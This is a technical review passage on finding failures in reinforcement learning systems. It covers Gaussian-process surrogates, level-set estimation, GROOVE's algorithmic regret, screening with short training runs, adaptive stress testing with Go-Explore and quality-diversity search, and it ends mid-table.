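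The lower confidence bound and the straddle score rank mazes identically when the predicted success rate is above the threshold, but differently when it is below. For example, a maze next to a known failure might have a predicted success rate of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Its probability of failure is almost 100% and its lower confidence bound is 0.00, so a tester using either measure would run it next. Its straddle score is −0.30, the same as the easy maze's, because the tester can already be confident about which side of the threshold it is on.

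The factor of 1.96 is a convention, but it affects which maze is chosen. With any factor below 1.25, both rules would select the borderline maze. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) draws the factor at random in each round, as the square root of a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom, and replaces negative scores with zero. In this example, the random version selects the unfamiliar maze in 46% of draws and the borderline maze in 42%. In the other 12%, all three mazes score zero.

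### When to stop mapping

Finding where a function lies above or below a threshold is called level-set estimation. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, developed a version of the straddle rule that also determines when to stop. After each run, their algorithm computes an interval around every prediction and keeps only the part that overlaps all earlier intervals for that environment. Once the interval lies on one side of the threshold, to within a small tolerance ε, the algorithm classifies the environment and never runs it again. It stops when it has classified every environment.

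Gotovos and colleagues prove that, with a probability the tester can set, their method misclassifies only environments whose true results are within ε of the threshold. The proof assumes that the true results follow the Gaussian process the tester chose, and it requires wide intervals. For 1,000 mazes and 95% confidence, their formula extends each interval 4.6 standard deviations either side of the prediction in the first round and 6.3 by the hundredth, instead of 1.96. They used 3 in their experiments, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to those results.

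The experiments used measurements of the response times of 1,568 internet servers and of chlorophyll levels in Lake Zurich. The new algorithm and the straddle rule performed about equally well. Both clearly beat a rule that always measures the most uncertain point and takes many of its measurements far from the threshold. The researchers did not compare these methods with random sampling.

They also tested choosing 30 points at a time, which is useful if a tester can run several environments in parallel. Taking the 30 highest-scoring points works badly because they tend to be close together. It is better to pick one point, recompute the uncertainties as if that run were finished, and then pick the next. This is possible because the uncertainty in a Gaussian process with fixed settings depends on where the tests are, not on their results. Batches chosen this way were only slightly less efficient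 than points chosen one at a time.

### How much adaptive search saves

Moss and colleagues compared adaptive search with uniform random sampling, regular grids and two other evenly spread designs. In each round, their method makes one run where the surrogate is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary, and one inside the predicted failure region. All three choices favour conditions that are likely in practice. On three artificial problems with two parameters, each method made 999 runs.

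| Test problem | Failures with uniform sampling | Failures with adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| One large failure region | 34% | 59% |
| Two square regions | 5% | 48% |
| Three smooth regions | 6% | 46% |

Moss and colleagues then applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying the plane's angle of approach and its distance from the runway. Adaptive search found 571 failures in 999 runs, whereas sampling typical landings would have found about six. Most of that difference probably comes from testing unusual approaches, which uniform sampling of the parameter space would also do. Their test problem with one large failure region was modelled on the runway detector's failures, and on that problem uniform sampling found more than half as many failures as adaptive search.

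A search can also find many failures and still produce a poor map. On the problem with two square regions, the researchers tried each of the three choices separately for 90 runs.

| Where the runs went | Runs that failed | Share of the parameter space classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain points | 4% | 98.0% |
| Predicted boundary | 41% | 96.0% |
| Predicted failure region | 71% | 96.0% |
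| All three in turn | 30% | 97.8% |

The algorithm fails in about 5% of this parameter space, so a map that labelled every point a success would be about 95% correct. The search that found the most failures produced a map only slightly more accurate than that.

The tests by Liao and colleagues are closer to the situation of a tester limited to 100 runs. They ran a robot arm in 2,331 arrangements across three tasks, such as picking up a block, while varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. They then used the recorded results to replay many searches of 100 trials, each starting with 30 random ones, and compared the surrogate's predictions with the actual scores. With adaptive search, the predictions typically matched the best accuracy of random testing after 20 to 40 fewer trials, and their accuracy varied less from one search to the next.

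Liao and colleagues nevertheless call random testing a strong baseline. They fitted a surrogate to the random results too, so the saving comes only from choosing the trials adaptively. They wanted to predict the robot's score in every environment, and rules for choosing trials for that purpose do not concentrate on failures.

### Failure regions the search never reaches

An adaptive search can reveal a great deal about one failure region and miss another. A random sample of 30 mazes, the number that Liao and colleagues start with, misses all 20 bad mazes more than half the time. Refitting the surrogate can then make matters worse. If every result so far is a success, the best-fitting length scale may be very long. The surrogate then has low uncertainty even about mazes far from any test, so the search is unlikely to test them.

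The straddle rule can also get stuck on a wrong threshold when the threshold depends on the results. Gotovos and colleagues tested a threshold set at 74% of the highest value in the lake, where the search had to estimate that maximum during sampling. The straddle rule settled on a wrong estimate and did not correct it. A tester who defines failure relative to the best score in the family faces the same risk.

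One warning sign is that all the failures found so far are close together. A stronger one is a failure in a maze where the surrogate confidently predicted success. To get such warnings, the tester has to reserve some runs for random mazes, as Yang and colleagues did. The tester can also set an upper limit on the length scales. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) add a term for uncertainty to their acquisition rule and prove that the search eventually explores the whole space even if the surrogate's starting assumptions are wrong. That guarantee applies only in the long run, so it is of limited help with 100 runs.

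### Too many parameters, or parameters without an order

Each result gives less information about the rest of the family as the number of parameters grows. Suppose that each length scale is half the range of its parameter. The formula used by Liao and colleagues then gives a correlation between two environments at the average squared distance from each other of 0.14 with three parameters and about 0.0000001 with 24. In the larger family, a typical run therefore provides almost no information about any other environment. The tester can recognise this problem when the uncertainty stays near its starting value almost everywhere after dozens of runs, or when the search keeps selecting the corners of the parameter space.

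If only a few parameters matter, fitting a separate length scale to each one can solve the problem. A parameter with no effect gets a very long length scale, so it barely changes the distance between environments. However, the tester needs enough runs to estimate the length scales. With 100 training runs, it may be safer to choose a few parameters in advance, using the structure of the environment or results from a proxy system.

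A trained policy usually comes with much more data than Indago uses. Indago learns only from each episode's parameters and outcome, while *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses every step in the agent's training log. Its surrogate learns to predict the next observation, the agent's next action, and whether the episode ends in failure. To score a new environment, the surrogate simulates several episodes and averages the predicted failures. On Indago's three tasks, with the same number of simulator runs, the best version found more new failures than the best competing surrogate: 29% more in parking (24 parameters), 22% more with the humanoid (47 parameters) and 79% more in driving.

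Xu and colleagues also found that old logs can make a surrogate inaccurate. When they reran 4,547 logged parking episodes with the final agent, 71 recorded failures became successes and 20 successes became failures, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Rerunning the recorded failures before fitting a surrogate would correct many of these outdated results.

The three camera positions in the robot tests (back, back-right and right) could be numbered in order, but some parameters, such as wall texture, have no natural order. Numbering brick 1, wood 2 and stone 3 makes the surrogate treat brick as more similar to wood than to stone. If its predictions are consistently too high for one texture and too low for another, the numbering may be the cause. The tester can instead compute ρ from the numerical parameters and multiply it by a fixed factor, such as 0.5, whenever the textures differ.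 Fitting a separate surrogate for each texture also works but leaves each one with less data.

### Results that vary between runs

A surrogate that treats every result as exact will predict a small failure region around each unlucky run. Isolated regions of predicted failure, each based on a single run, are a sign of this problem. Including the variance of a single run, v, in the surrogate corrects it. The prediction for the maze used in a run then moves only a fraction s²/(s² + v) of the way towards the result, where s² is the surrogate's variance for that maze before the run.

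The unfamiliar maze from the earlier example has a predicted success rate of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.30. A single pass-or-fail run has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the fraction is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36. One failed run lowers the prediction to 0.51, just above the threshold, and a second lowers it to 0.38. The first failure also raises the straddle score from 0.29 to 0.46, so the rule is likely to select the same maze again. This is the same idea as running extra seeds where a run has failed.

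This requires a search that can repeat an environment. The searches that Liao and colleagues replayed never chose the same arrangement twice. The researchers assumed that chance variation was negligible because the robot had behaved consistently when they repeated fixed arrangements. Even so, the surrogate's error levelled off above zero, which they suggest may reflect random variation. The error also fell faster when they set a minimum noise level.

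Noise also weakens the evenly spaced design described earlier. Only one of its 50 runs is in the block of bad mazes, so if 60% of runs there fail, the design misses the region 40% of the time. Adaptive search can still help when outcomes are random. In a simulated navigation task, Moss and colleagues found failures in about 9% of runs with adaptive search, compared with 0.041% when they sampled typical starting positions.

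Letham et al. (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, derive rules for tests that only pass or fail. The rules are based on how each possible result of the next run would change the map of the failure region. Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, in *Truncated Variance Reduction*, cover the case where the tester can get a less noisy result by using more compute, for example by averaging five seeds instead of running one.

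### Abrupt changes

A Gaussian process usually assumes that results change gradually. Suppose an algorithm always succeeds up to a wall density of 34% and always fails above it. A smooth surrogate fitted to runs at densities of 20% and 40% might predict a 50% success rate at a density of 30%, although no maze in the family has that rate.

In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) measured how much this matters. They scored each predicted boundary by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In one simulation, a ball rolls over a hill between two hollows and comes to rest in one of them, depending on its speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls. The straddle rule with a Gaussian process never reached an F1 of 0.97 in this simulation with up to 250 runs. In a model of a genetic switch with four parameters,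 no search based on a Gaussian process reached 0.95 from any starting set.

Betti and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a support vector machine, a classifier that learns only which side of the threshold each result is on. It places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest successes and failures. The classifier scored higher in both simulations, although the Gaussian process did well on the rolling ball when there were few runs. They note that Gaussian processes are more efficient when results change smoothly. A tester can therefore start with a Gaussian process and switch to a classifier if the results cluster at two extremes and the errors near the boundary stop shrinking.

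Classifiers also need a suitable acquisition rule. Running the environment closest to the predicted boundary each time tends to test the same stretch repeatedly, and on two strongly curved boundaries this rule located the boundary less accurately than random sampling did. Betti and colleagues instead generate many candidates along the whole predicted boundary and choose a widely spaced subset. On the most sharply curved boundary, random sampling was still better than every adaptive method in the early rounds, so they suggest a larger starting set when the tester expects a complicated boundary.

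## When every test is a training run

Testing a trained policy takes one episode, but testing a learning algorithm takes a whole training run. Search guided by old failures needed a median of 33 episodes to make the simulated humanoid fall. Running the humanoid's training algorithm once in each of 33 environments would take about 10 million episodes, at 300,000 per run. The result of each run would also depend on its random seed.

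### Comparing two learning algorithms in the same environment

Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, ran a search of this kind in small grid worlds. They wanted to improve a learned update rule, which is a neural network that reads an agent's experience and determines how the agent should change. An earlier method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), trains such a rule without looking for environments where it does badly. Their method, GROOVE, adds that search:

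1. Half the time, GROOVE generates a random grid world, which can vary in size, walls, episode length and the objects that give rewards. Otherwise it takes one from a buffer of up to 4,000 stored grid worlds.
2. It trains a new agent there with the learned rule, and adjusts the rule during training to raise agents' returns.
3. It trains a second agent in the same grid world with A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm.
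4. When training ends, it subtracts the first agent's return from the second's. This gap is the algorithmic regret.
5. It updates the buffer with the new score, so that grid worlds with large gaps stay available for further training.

If A2C reaches a return of 0.9 and the learned rule reaches 0.3, the algorithmic regret is 0.6. GROOVE's score compares what the two algorithms achieve by the end of training, whereas PAIRED's compares how well two half-trained policies perform at that moment. Each GROOVE score therefore takes two training runs, which is one reason Jackson and colleagues stored random grid worlds instead of training a network to design them. The search was practical because the agents were tiny. All of GROOVE's training took three hours on one graphics processor.

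### Whether the gap finds useful environments

To test the score, the researchers trained a rule with LPG, ranked 10,000 new grid worlds by the rule's algorithmic regret, and trained fresh rules on the highest-ranked ones. They tested these rules on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Rules trained on high-regret grid worlds did better overall than rules trained on the same number of random ones. The advantage shrank as the training sets grew, since larger sets included grid worlds with lower regret. With more than 64 grid worlds, rules from each kind of training set did better on two of the four games.

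The full method also made the rule more reliable in new grid worlds. LPG's rule earned less than 75% of A2C's return in nearly three times as many of these worlds as GROOVE's rule did, though the two rules did about equally well in the easier half. On full Atari games, GROOVE's rule had the higher average score in 39 and LPG's in 17, with one tie. On four Procgen games, GROOVE did better on two and LPG on one. Neither rule matched the best hand-designed algorithms on Atari.

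These results show that training on high-regret environments improves a rule. They are only indirect evidence that the score finds repeatable failures, because the researchers did not report how often a large gap reappeared with new seeds.

The choice of reference mattered a lot. Jackson and colleagues replaced algorithmic regret with four other scores and compared the resulting rules on MinAtar. Algorithmic regret did best on all four games, while two estimates based on the agent's own prediction errors clearly beat random selection on only one. Even exact regret, which is easy to calculate in a grid world, did worse than algorithmic regret.

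The researchers suggest that exact regret favours artificially difficult environments because it does not account for training time. If a maze has a solution that no algorithm can learn in the time allowed, its exact regret is large but its algorithmic regret is close to zero. Algorithmic regret is more useful to a tester, since a large value shows that another algorithm did learn in that environment.

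A2C was also a better reference than PPO, which learned less well in these grid worlds. But A2C failed to learn in most Procgen environments, so comparing another algorithm with it there would reveal little.

### Work since GROOVE

Later work has trained learned rules on more varied environments. DiscoRL produced a rule called Disco103 by training on 103 human-designed games. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), the rule can match or beat hand-designed rules on several benchmarks.

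Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built a generator of billions of tasks in which an AI agent has to invent a learning algorithm. The generator tests each algorithm on datasets the agent has not seen, and the algorithm often does worse on them. Goldie and colleagues suggest choosing tasks adaptively, but in their own experiment they drew tasks at random.

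*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used random neural networks as games. It trained two agents briefly in each candidate game and kept only those where both beat simple patterns of actions. This selects games that an existing algorithm can learn quickly, whereas GROOVE looks for games where the learned rule falls behind. *GREMLIN* also screened the games only once, before training the rule.

Training a rule takes so much compute that researchers usually use very few seeds. Gaspard trained his rule once. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) used one seed for each learned algorithm and describes this as standard procedure.

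### Shorter runs and smaller networks

A tester can get more results from the same amount of compute by using less of it on each test. The main options are to shorten the training, shrink the network, or use fewer seeds.

Most of the evidence on shorter training comes from hyperparameter search, the search for an algorithm's best settings. *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2023) trained 200 settings for one pass through the data, then trained the best three for 100 passes. This took 500 passes instead of 20,000 and ended with a similar error. But *PriorBand* (2023) found that the rank correlation between results at 10% of full training and final results reaches 0.8 on some benchmarks but not others.

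These studies used supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of examples. Early results can be less reliable in reinforcement learning. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for Physics-based Character Animation* (2021) shows body designs that did worse early in training but did well in the end. In *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020), Hertel, Baldi and Gillen found that dropping poor performers early can harm a search for good settings.

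Smaller networks have given promising but limited results. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters using the same five settings. The settings ranked the same for both models, except that two neighbours swapped places (a rank correlation of 0.90). But learning rates that worked well for the small model could make the large one overfit. *Frozen Layers* (2025) keeps the full network but trains only some of its layers. Training 40% of the layers gave almost the same ranking of settings as training them all, though this result did not come from reinforcement learning.

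All these studies rank different settings on the same task, but a tester looking for failures has to rank different environments for the same algorithm. A test that takes little compute may be good at one kind of ranking but not the other.

### Extrapolating the learning curve

A short run also shows how fast the score is changing, and a tester can use this to predict where it will end up. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this S-shaped curve to the training of language models on maths problems:

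R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after an amount of compute C. R₀ is the starting rate, A is the final plateau, Cmid is the compute needed for half the improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is. For stable training methods, a curve fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 8,000. In three repeated runs, the estimates of A varied by about 0.02.

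A tenth of a run gives much less data to fit. Khatri and colleagues left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable. A tenth of a 16,000 GPU-hour run is 1,600 GPU-hours, so they would have discarded nearly all of it.

A short learning curve may also be consistent with several predictions. Suppose an agent's success rate is 20% after 2.5% of full training, 30% after 5% and 40% after 10%. An S-shaped curve with a plateau of 60% passes through all three points and predicts 57% at the end of training. A curve that rises 10 percentage points each time compute doubles also passes through them, but predicts 73%. If a success rate below 60% counts as a failure, only the first curve predicts one.

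*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both kinds of curve to the first 200 steps of training, then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The curves were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200, but after that one showed steady improvement while the other levelled off. Predictions were reliable for maths but less so for coding and planning, which differed more from the training tasks.

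In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) predict a range of possible outcomes for a supervised learning run instead of a single curve. Using these predictions to stop unpromising runs made model selection two to six times faster on 45 of 53 datasets.

### Screening 400 mazes

In the maze family, the tester could use 40 of the 100 runs to screen 400 mazes, training with one seed in each for a tenth of the usual length. The other 60 runs would test 12 suspicious mazes at full length with five seeds each. On average, the 400 mazes contain 8 of the 20 bad ones, whereas 20 mazes tested at full length from the start contain 0.4. The chance that the screen includes no bad maze is less than 1 in 27,000.

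But the tester can confirm only 12 mazes, and the screen may flag many more. The table assumes that every short run in a bad maze fails and that the tester picks 12 of the flagged mazes at random.

| Healthy mazes not yet learned at a tenth of training | Mazes flagged | Bad mazes among the 12 confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 |
| 5% | 28 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 86 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 204 | 0.5 |

The earlier plan runs one full-length seed in each of 80 mazes and repeats the runs that fail. It covers a fifth as many mazes as the screen of 400 short runs, but it can follow up nearly all its failures. The screen therefore finds more bad mazes only if the tester can confirm more than a fifth of those it flags, which means that fewer than about 60 of the short runs fail.

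The tester can confirm more bad mazes by doing the confirmation runs in stages. With 28 flagged mazes, the first stage is to continue the short runs to full length in all of them, which takes the equivalent of 25 full runs. If the slow learners succeed by the end, only the 8 bad mazes remain, and four more seeds in each take 32 runs. This confirms all 8 bad mazes instead of 3.5 and uses 57 of the 60 runs.

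Finishing 86 short runs would take as much training as 77 full runs. Instead, the tester can extend them a little at a time and drop each maze once the algorithm has learned it. This requires saving the short runs and giving them the same settings as the start of a full run. For example, if the algorithm explores less as training goes on, a short run should cover only the first tenth of that schedule.

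### Slow learners and late collapses

Gaspard's results show how misleading a short run can be. He tested several learning rules after 500,000 steps and again after the full 4 million. The table gives their average returns, where higher is better.

| Game and learning rule | At 500,000 steps | At 4 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, GREMLIN | −499 | −227 |
| Acrobot, DQN | −88 | −82 |
| LunarLander, GREMLIN | −53 | 47 |
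| LunarLander, DQN | 76 | 188 |
| Qbert, Disco103 | 327 | 874 |

In Acrobot, an agent must swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height, and a score of −500 means it never got there. A screen would have flagged Acrobot as a failure for GREMLIN, the rule that Gaspard trained, yet four of GREMLIN's five agents eventually learned to reach the target. DQN had almost finished improving by the time the screen would have ended, so a screen length that suits one algorithm may be too short for another.

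Longer screens can be more reliable. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained agents to control simulated bodies from images, with 40 seeds per task. In a walking task, most runs that had not improved by halfway through training never did. The failed runs were stuck because the agent always chose nearly the largest possible actions, where its learning signal almost disappeared. Successful runs started in the same state but escaped it, so the two kinds of run looked alike early in training.

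The opposite mistake is to pass an environment where training later collapses. Khatri and colleagues found that some training methods became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. A screen lasting a tenth of a 16,000 GPU-hour run would end at 1,600, too early to show this. Extrapolating from the screen's results wouldn't predict the collapse either, because the curves usually fitted to such results only rise. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) notes that curves that change direction contradict all existing models.

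### Environments where only some seeds fail

A single seed can also give the wrong answer after full training. *SPIRE* (2024), which trains robot arms by combining planning, imitation and reinforcement learning, reports the success rates of five runs per task. In a three-part assembly task, one run had a success rate of 22% and the other four at least 98%. In a tool-hanging task, two runs had rates of 0% and 6%, and the other three at least 82%.

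Averages can hide this pattern. In the hardest setting of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), about 40% of runs scored around 0.09 and 60% around 0.80. The average would be 0.52, far from both groups. The percentages are rough because there were only ten runs.

If 60% of runs fail in each bad maze, a screen with one seed flags about five of the eight bad mazes and misses the other three. As with full-length runs, it is better to screen more mazes than to add a second seed, because screening 200 mazes with two seeds each would flag only 3.4 bad ones on average.

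Testers can't easily tell in advance which seeds will fail. Bjorck and colleagues started pairs of runs with identical networks and initial experience, but let later random events differ. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. In a grid-world task from *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), two seeds both succeeded 35% of the time during training but scored 59% and 39% in the final evaluation.

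Repeated runs should also vary everything that could vary in practice. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* trained agents on three batches of data, with eight seeds per batch. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in results, and much of the rest came from the choice of data. Varying only the seed would therefore have made the results look far more consistent than they were.

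Some of this variation comes from a fault in the algorithm that developers can fix. Bjorck and colleagues limited the size of the signals inside the network and made a few other changes, which cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks to less than a third of what it had been.

### Auditing the screen

To find out what the screen misses, the tester can randomly pick 10 of the mazes it passed and continue those runs to full length. This takes nine run-equivalents, so under the original plan the tester can confirm 10 suspicious mazes instead of 12. The choice has to be random because if the tester picked the passed mazes with the lowest scores, the tester would learn little about mazes where training looks healthy and then collapses.

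If training collapses late in 20% of the passed mazes, ten audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one collapse. If it collapses in only 2%, the chance is 18%. Ten audits without a collapse are therefore good evidence against a widespread problem, but not against a small failure region.

A failed audit may be bad luck. At the 5% rate used earlier, ten healthy mazes produce at least one failed run 40% of the time, so the tester should run four more seeds in the maze that failed. If the failure persists, the screen may be missing many bad mazes. One bad maze in ten audits suggests about 37 among the 372 that passed, more than the 28 that the screen flagged. That estimate is very rough with so few audits, but it is reason enough to lengthen the screen before relying on it further.

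## Searching large spaces for many different failures

Three numbers can set a maze's wall density, distance to the goal and reward noise, but they don't determine where each wall stands. If every square of a 13 by 13 grid can be open or blocked, there are about 10^51 layouts. A traffic simulation that varies six numbers at each of 50 steps has 300 parameters. As described earlier, a surrogate like the Gaussian process is of little use with so many parameters, so testers usually search for failures directly instead of mapping the failure region. The search can take thousands or millions of episodes, so nearly all of this work tests trained policies rather than learning algorithms.

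### Mutating a compressed description

Evolutionary search needs only a score from each episode. The tester runs the agent in a batch of random layouts and keeps the layouts with the lowest scores. The tester then copies these layouts with small random changes, called mutations, such as moving one wall, runs the agent in the copies, and repeats the process.

This works badly if most mutations break the environment. Changing random pixels in a picture of a race track, for example, leaves holes in the road instead of making a new track. Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoided the problem by searching a compressed description of each environment:

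1. A hand-written program generates a set of example worlds.
2. A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, learns to compress each world into a short list of numbers, z, and to rebuild a world G(z) from any such list.
3. The agents train in worlds that the network generates.
4. An optimiser proposes values of z, observes how the agents do in the resulting worlds, and uses the scores to propose new values.

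The researchers used two optimisers, Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES. Bayesian optimisation is an adaptive search of the kind described earlier. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best candidates.

In one test game, four agents compete to harvest resources, which grow back faster when other resources are nearby. The agents' average reward was 0.61, but the search found an arrangement of resources and walls that cut it to 0.05. In a racing game, the agent scored 0.99 on the most favourable track, but the search found a track with many sharp corners where the agent consistently crashed and scored 0.13.

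The racing result is better evidence of a fault in the agent than the harvest result. The harvest layout spread the resources so far apart that they lost the regrowth bonus, which would reduce the reward of even the best agents. Everett and colleagues minimised reward instead of regret, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 0.61 to 0.05 the agents could have avoided. The racing crashes seem avoidable, because when the researchers trained new agents on tracks that caused crashes more than half the time, the crash rate fell from 11% to 4%. The new agents drove more slowly, which reduced their reward by 5%.

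Searching z also limits which failures the tester can find. If none of the example worlds has a hairpin bend, the network probably can't produce one, so the search will miss any failure that requires one.

### An adversary that chooses disturbances

Some failures depend on a sequence of events during the episode. Adaptive stress testing searches for them with a second agent, the adversary, which chooses a disturbance at every step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a car's sensors. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes the system under test fail.

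Let P(xₜ | sₜ) be the probability of disturbance xₜ in situation sₜ. The adversary looks for the sequence with the highest product of these probabilities among all sequences that end in failure. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which can serve as a return. The reward at each step, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, describe it, is therefore:

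- 0 if the system has failed
- −∞ if time has run out without a failure
- log P(xₜ | sₜ) otherwise

In practice, testers replace −∞ with a large finite penalty. They often also subtract the miss distance, such as the gap between the car and the pedestrian when time runs out, so that near misses score better than uneventful episodes.

Without the miss distance, this reward can lead the adversary away from failures. Suppose a gust of wind hits a drone with probability 0.1 at each of 50 steps, and the drone crashes only if gusts hit it at all of the last ten steps. A calm step adds log 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward, and a gust adds log 0.1 = −2.30. An episode whose only gusts are at nine of the last ten steps scores about 20 points lower than a completely calm one, since both receive the same penalty for not ending in a crash. The adversary therefore learns to choose calm. If it starts by choosing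 gusts half the time, it will cause a crash about once in 1,024 episodes, but once it chooses them only 10% of the time, that rate falls to once in ten billion.

Koren and Kochenderfer measured this effect in a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. In the easy version, the reward included the miss distance, and ordinary disturbances were enough to cause a collision. The medium version removed the miss distance from the reward and required unlikely disturbances to cause a collision. The hard version also halved the length of each step, so the adversary had to choose 100 disturbances instead of 50. Each method had 100 iterations to find a collision.

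| Search method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep reinforcement learning (PPO) | Found | Not found | Not found |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Found | Found | Not found |
| Go-Explore | Found | Found | Found |

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible sequences and extends the most promising branches. Go-Explore was designed for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are also rare. It works as follows:

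1. It stores the situations it has reached, each with the sequence of disturbances that led there.
2. It picks a stored situation, favouring those it has seldom visited and those with a high estimated value.
3. It replays the stored sequence to return there, then tries random disturbances from that point.
4. It stores any new situation, and replaces an old record if it finds a shorter or higher-scoring route.

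In the drone example, a search that can return to the state reached after five gusts needs to find only five more, which random choices produce on average once in 32 attempts. The method requires a simulator that gives the same result whenever it replays the same sequence.

Go-Explore was best at finding any failure, but deep reinforcement learning found more likely collisions in the easy version, and tree search did so in the medium version. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore added a second phase, which starts training a neural network at the last step of a known failure and then moves the starting point back one step at a time. This produced more likely failures whichever method had found the original. A tester with a sparse failure signal can use Go-Explore to find a first crash, then use the second phase to look for a more probable version of it.

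*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision-avoidance system. The adversary steers two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. An earlier version with one adversarial ship had found only near misses. The new adversary caused collisions in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on, and a version whose network had no memory of earlier observations caused them in 58. Training took 10 million decisions, with at most ten per voyage, and so required at least a million simulated voyages.

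### Why one score leads to one failure

Suppose a racing agent scores 0.10 on tracks with a hairpin bend and 0.15 on tracks that suddenly narrow. A search for the lowest score will discard the narrow tracks and use its remaining trials on different hairpins. An adversary in adaptive stress testing has the same limitation, because it gets the most reward by repeating the most likely crash. The same problem occurred in practice with Indago's genetic search, which found the most failures in the driving task, but mostly similar ones.

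*RoboFail* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2024) tries to get a list of failures from a single adversary. The adversary makes one of a fixed set of changes to a robot's surroundings, such as turning the table red. It receives a reward of 1,000 if the robot then fails its task and a small penalty if the robot succeeds. After training, *RoboFail* treats the adversary's probability of choosing each change as the likelihood of the corresponding failure. It also computes the entropy of these probabilities, which is higher when they are more even and ranged from 2.11 to 2.79 across the robot policies tested.

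These probabilities always add up to 1, so they are not failure rates. A robot that fails 90% of the time after every change could produce the same even distribution as one that fails 9% of the time. The probabilities also depend on how long the adversary trains. If one change causes more failures than any other, a fully trained adversary will choose it every time, and the other changes will have a probability of 0 even if they also cause failures. Sagar and Senanayake mention 20 possible changes. Testing each one 50 times would give actual failure rates and take only 1,000 episodes.

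One remedy, used by Parashar and colleagues, is to score scenarios higher if they differ from those already tested. Another is to select environments by comparing each one only with others of the same kind.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for the worst environment of each kind. The tester first chooses descriptors, which are measurements that define the kinds. They can describe the environment, such as the number of walls in a maze, or the agent's behaviour, such as where it stopped. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out in general form. Applied to failures, it works like this:

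1. Divide the range of each descriptor into intervals, so that the descriptors together form a grid of cells.
2. Run the agent in some random environments and put each environment in the cell that matches its descriptors.
3. Pick stored environments at random and mutate them.
4. Run the agent in each mutated environment and find its cell. Store it if the cell is empty or if the agent did worse than in the environment already there.
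5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a small grid of mazes has these success rates:

| | Short route to the goal | Long route to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Few walls | 95% | 70% |
| Many walls | 40% | 5% |

A mutation produces a maze with many walls and a short route, where the agent succeeds 30% of the time. A search for the single worst maze would discard it, because it has already found one with a 5% success rate. MAP-Elites stores it in place of the maze in the same cell, which has a 40% success rate. Another mutation might then lengthen the new maze's route, which would move it into a different cell and could reveal a failure there.

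Chance failures distort this grid because each cell keeps its worst result, which may be due to bad luck. If 5% of runs fail by chance, a cell whose mazes cause no other failures still has a 92% chance of recording a failure after 50 runs. As with other searches, the tester has to rerun the stored environments to confirm the failures.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) used MAP-Elites to test robots that have to infer what a human operator wants, varying the surroundings and the human's actions. MAP-Elites explored the possible scenarios more effectively than random sampling or optimising a single score, and it found some failures that surprised the researchers. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treated testing trained policies as the same kind of search.

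### When the search is slower than random testing

Quality-diversity search can be a poor way to find the first failure. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) compared it with several other methods on four simulated agents, which each failed from 56 to 226 of 100,000 random starts. The table gives the number of tests each method needed to find a failure, averaged over 20 searches.

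| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
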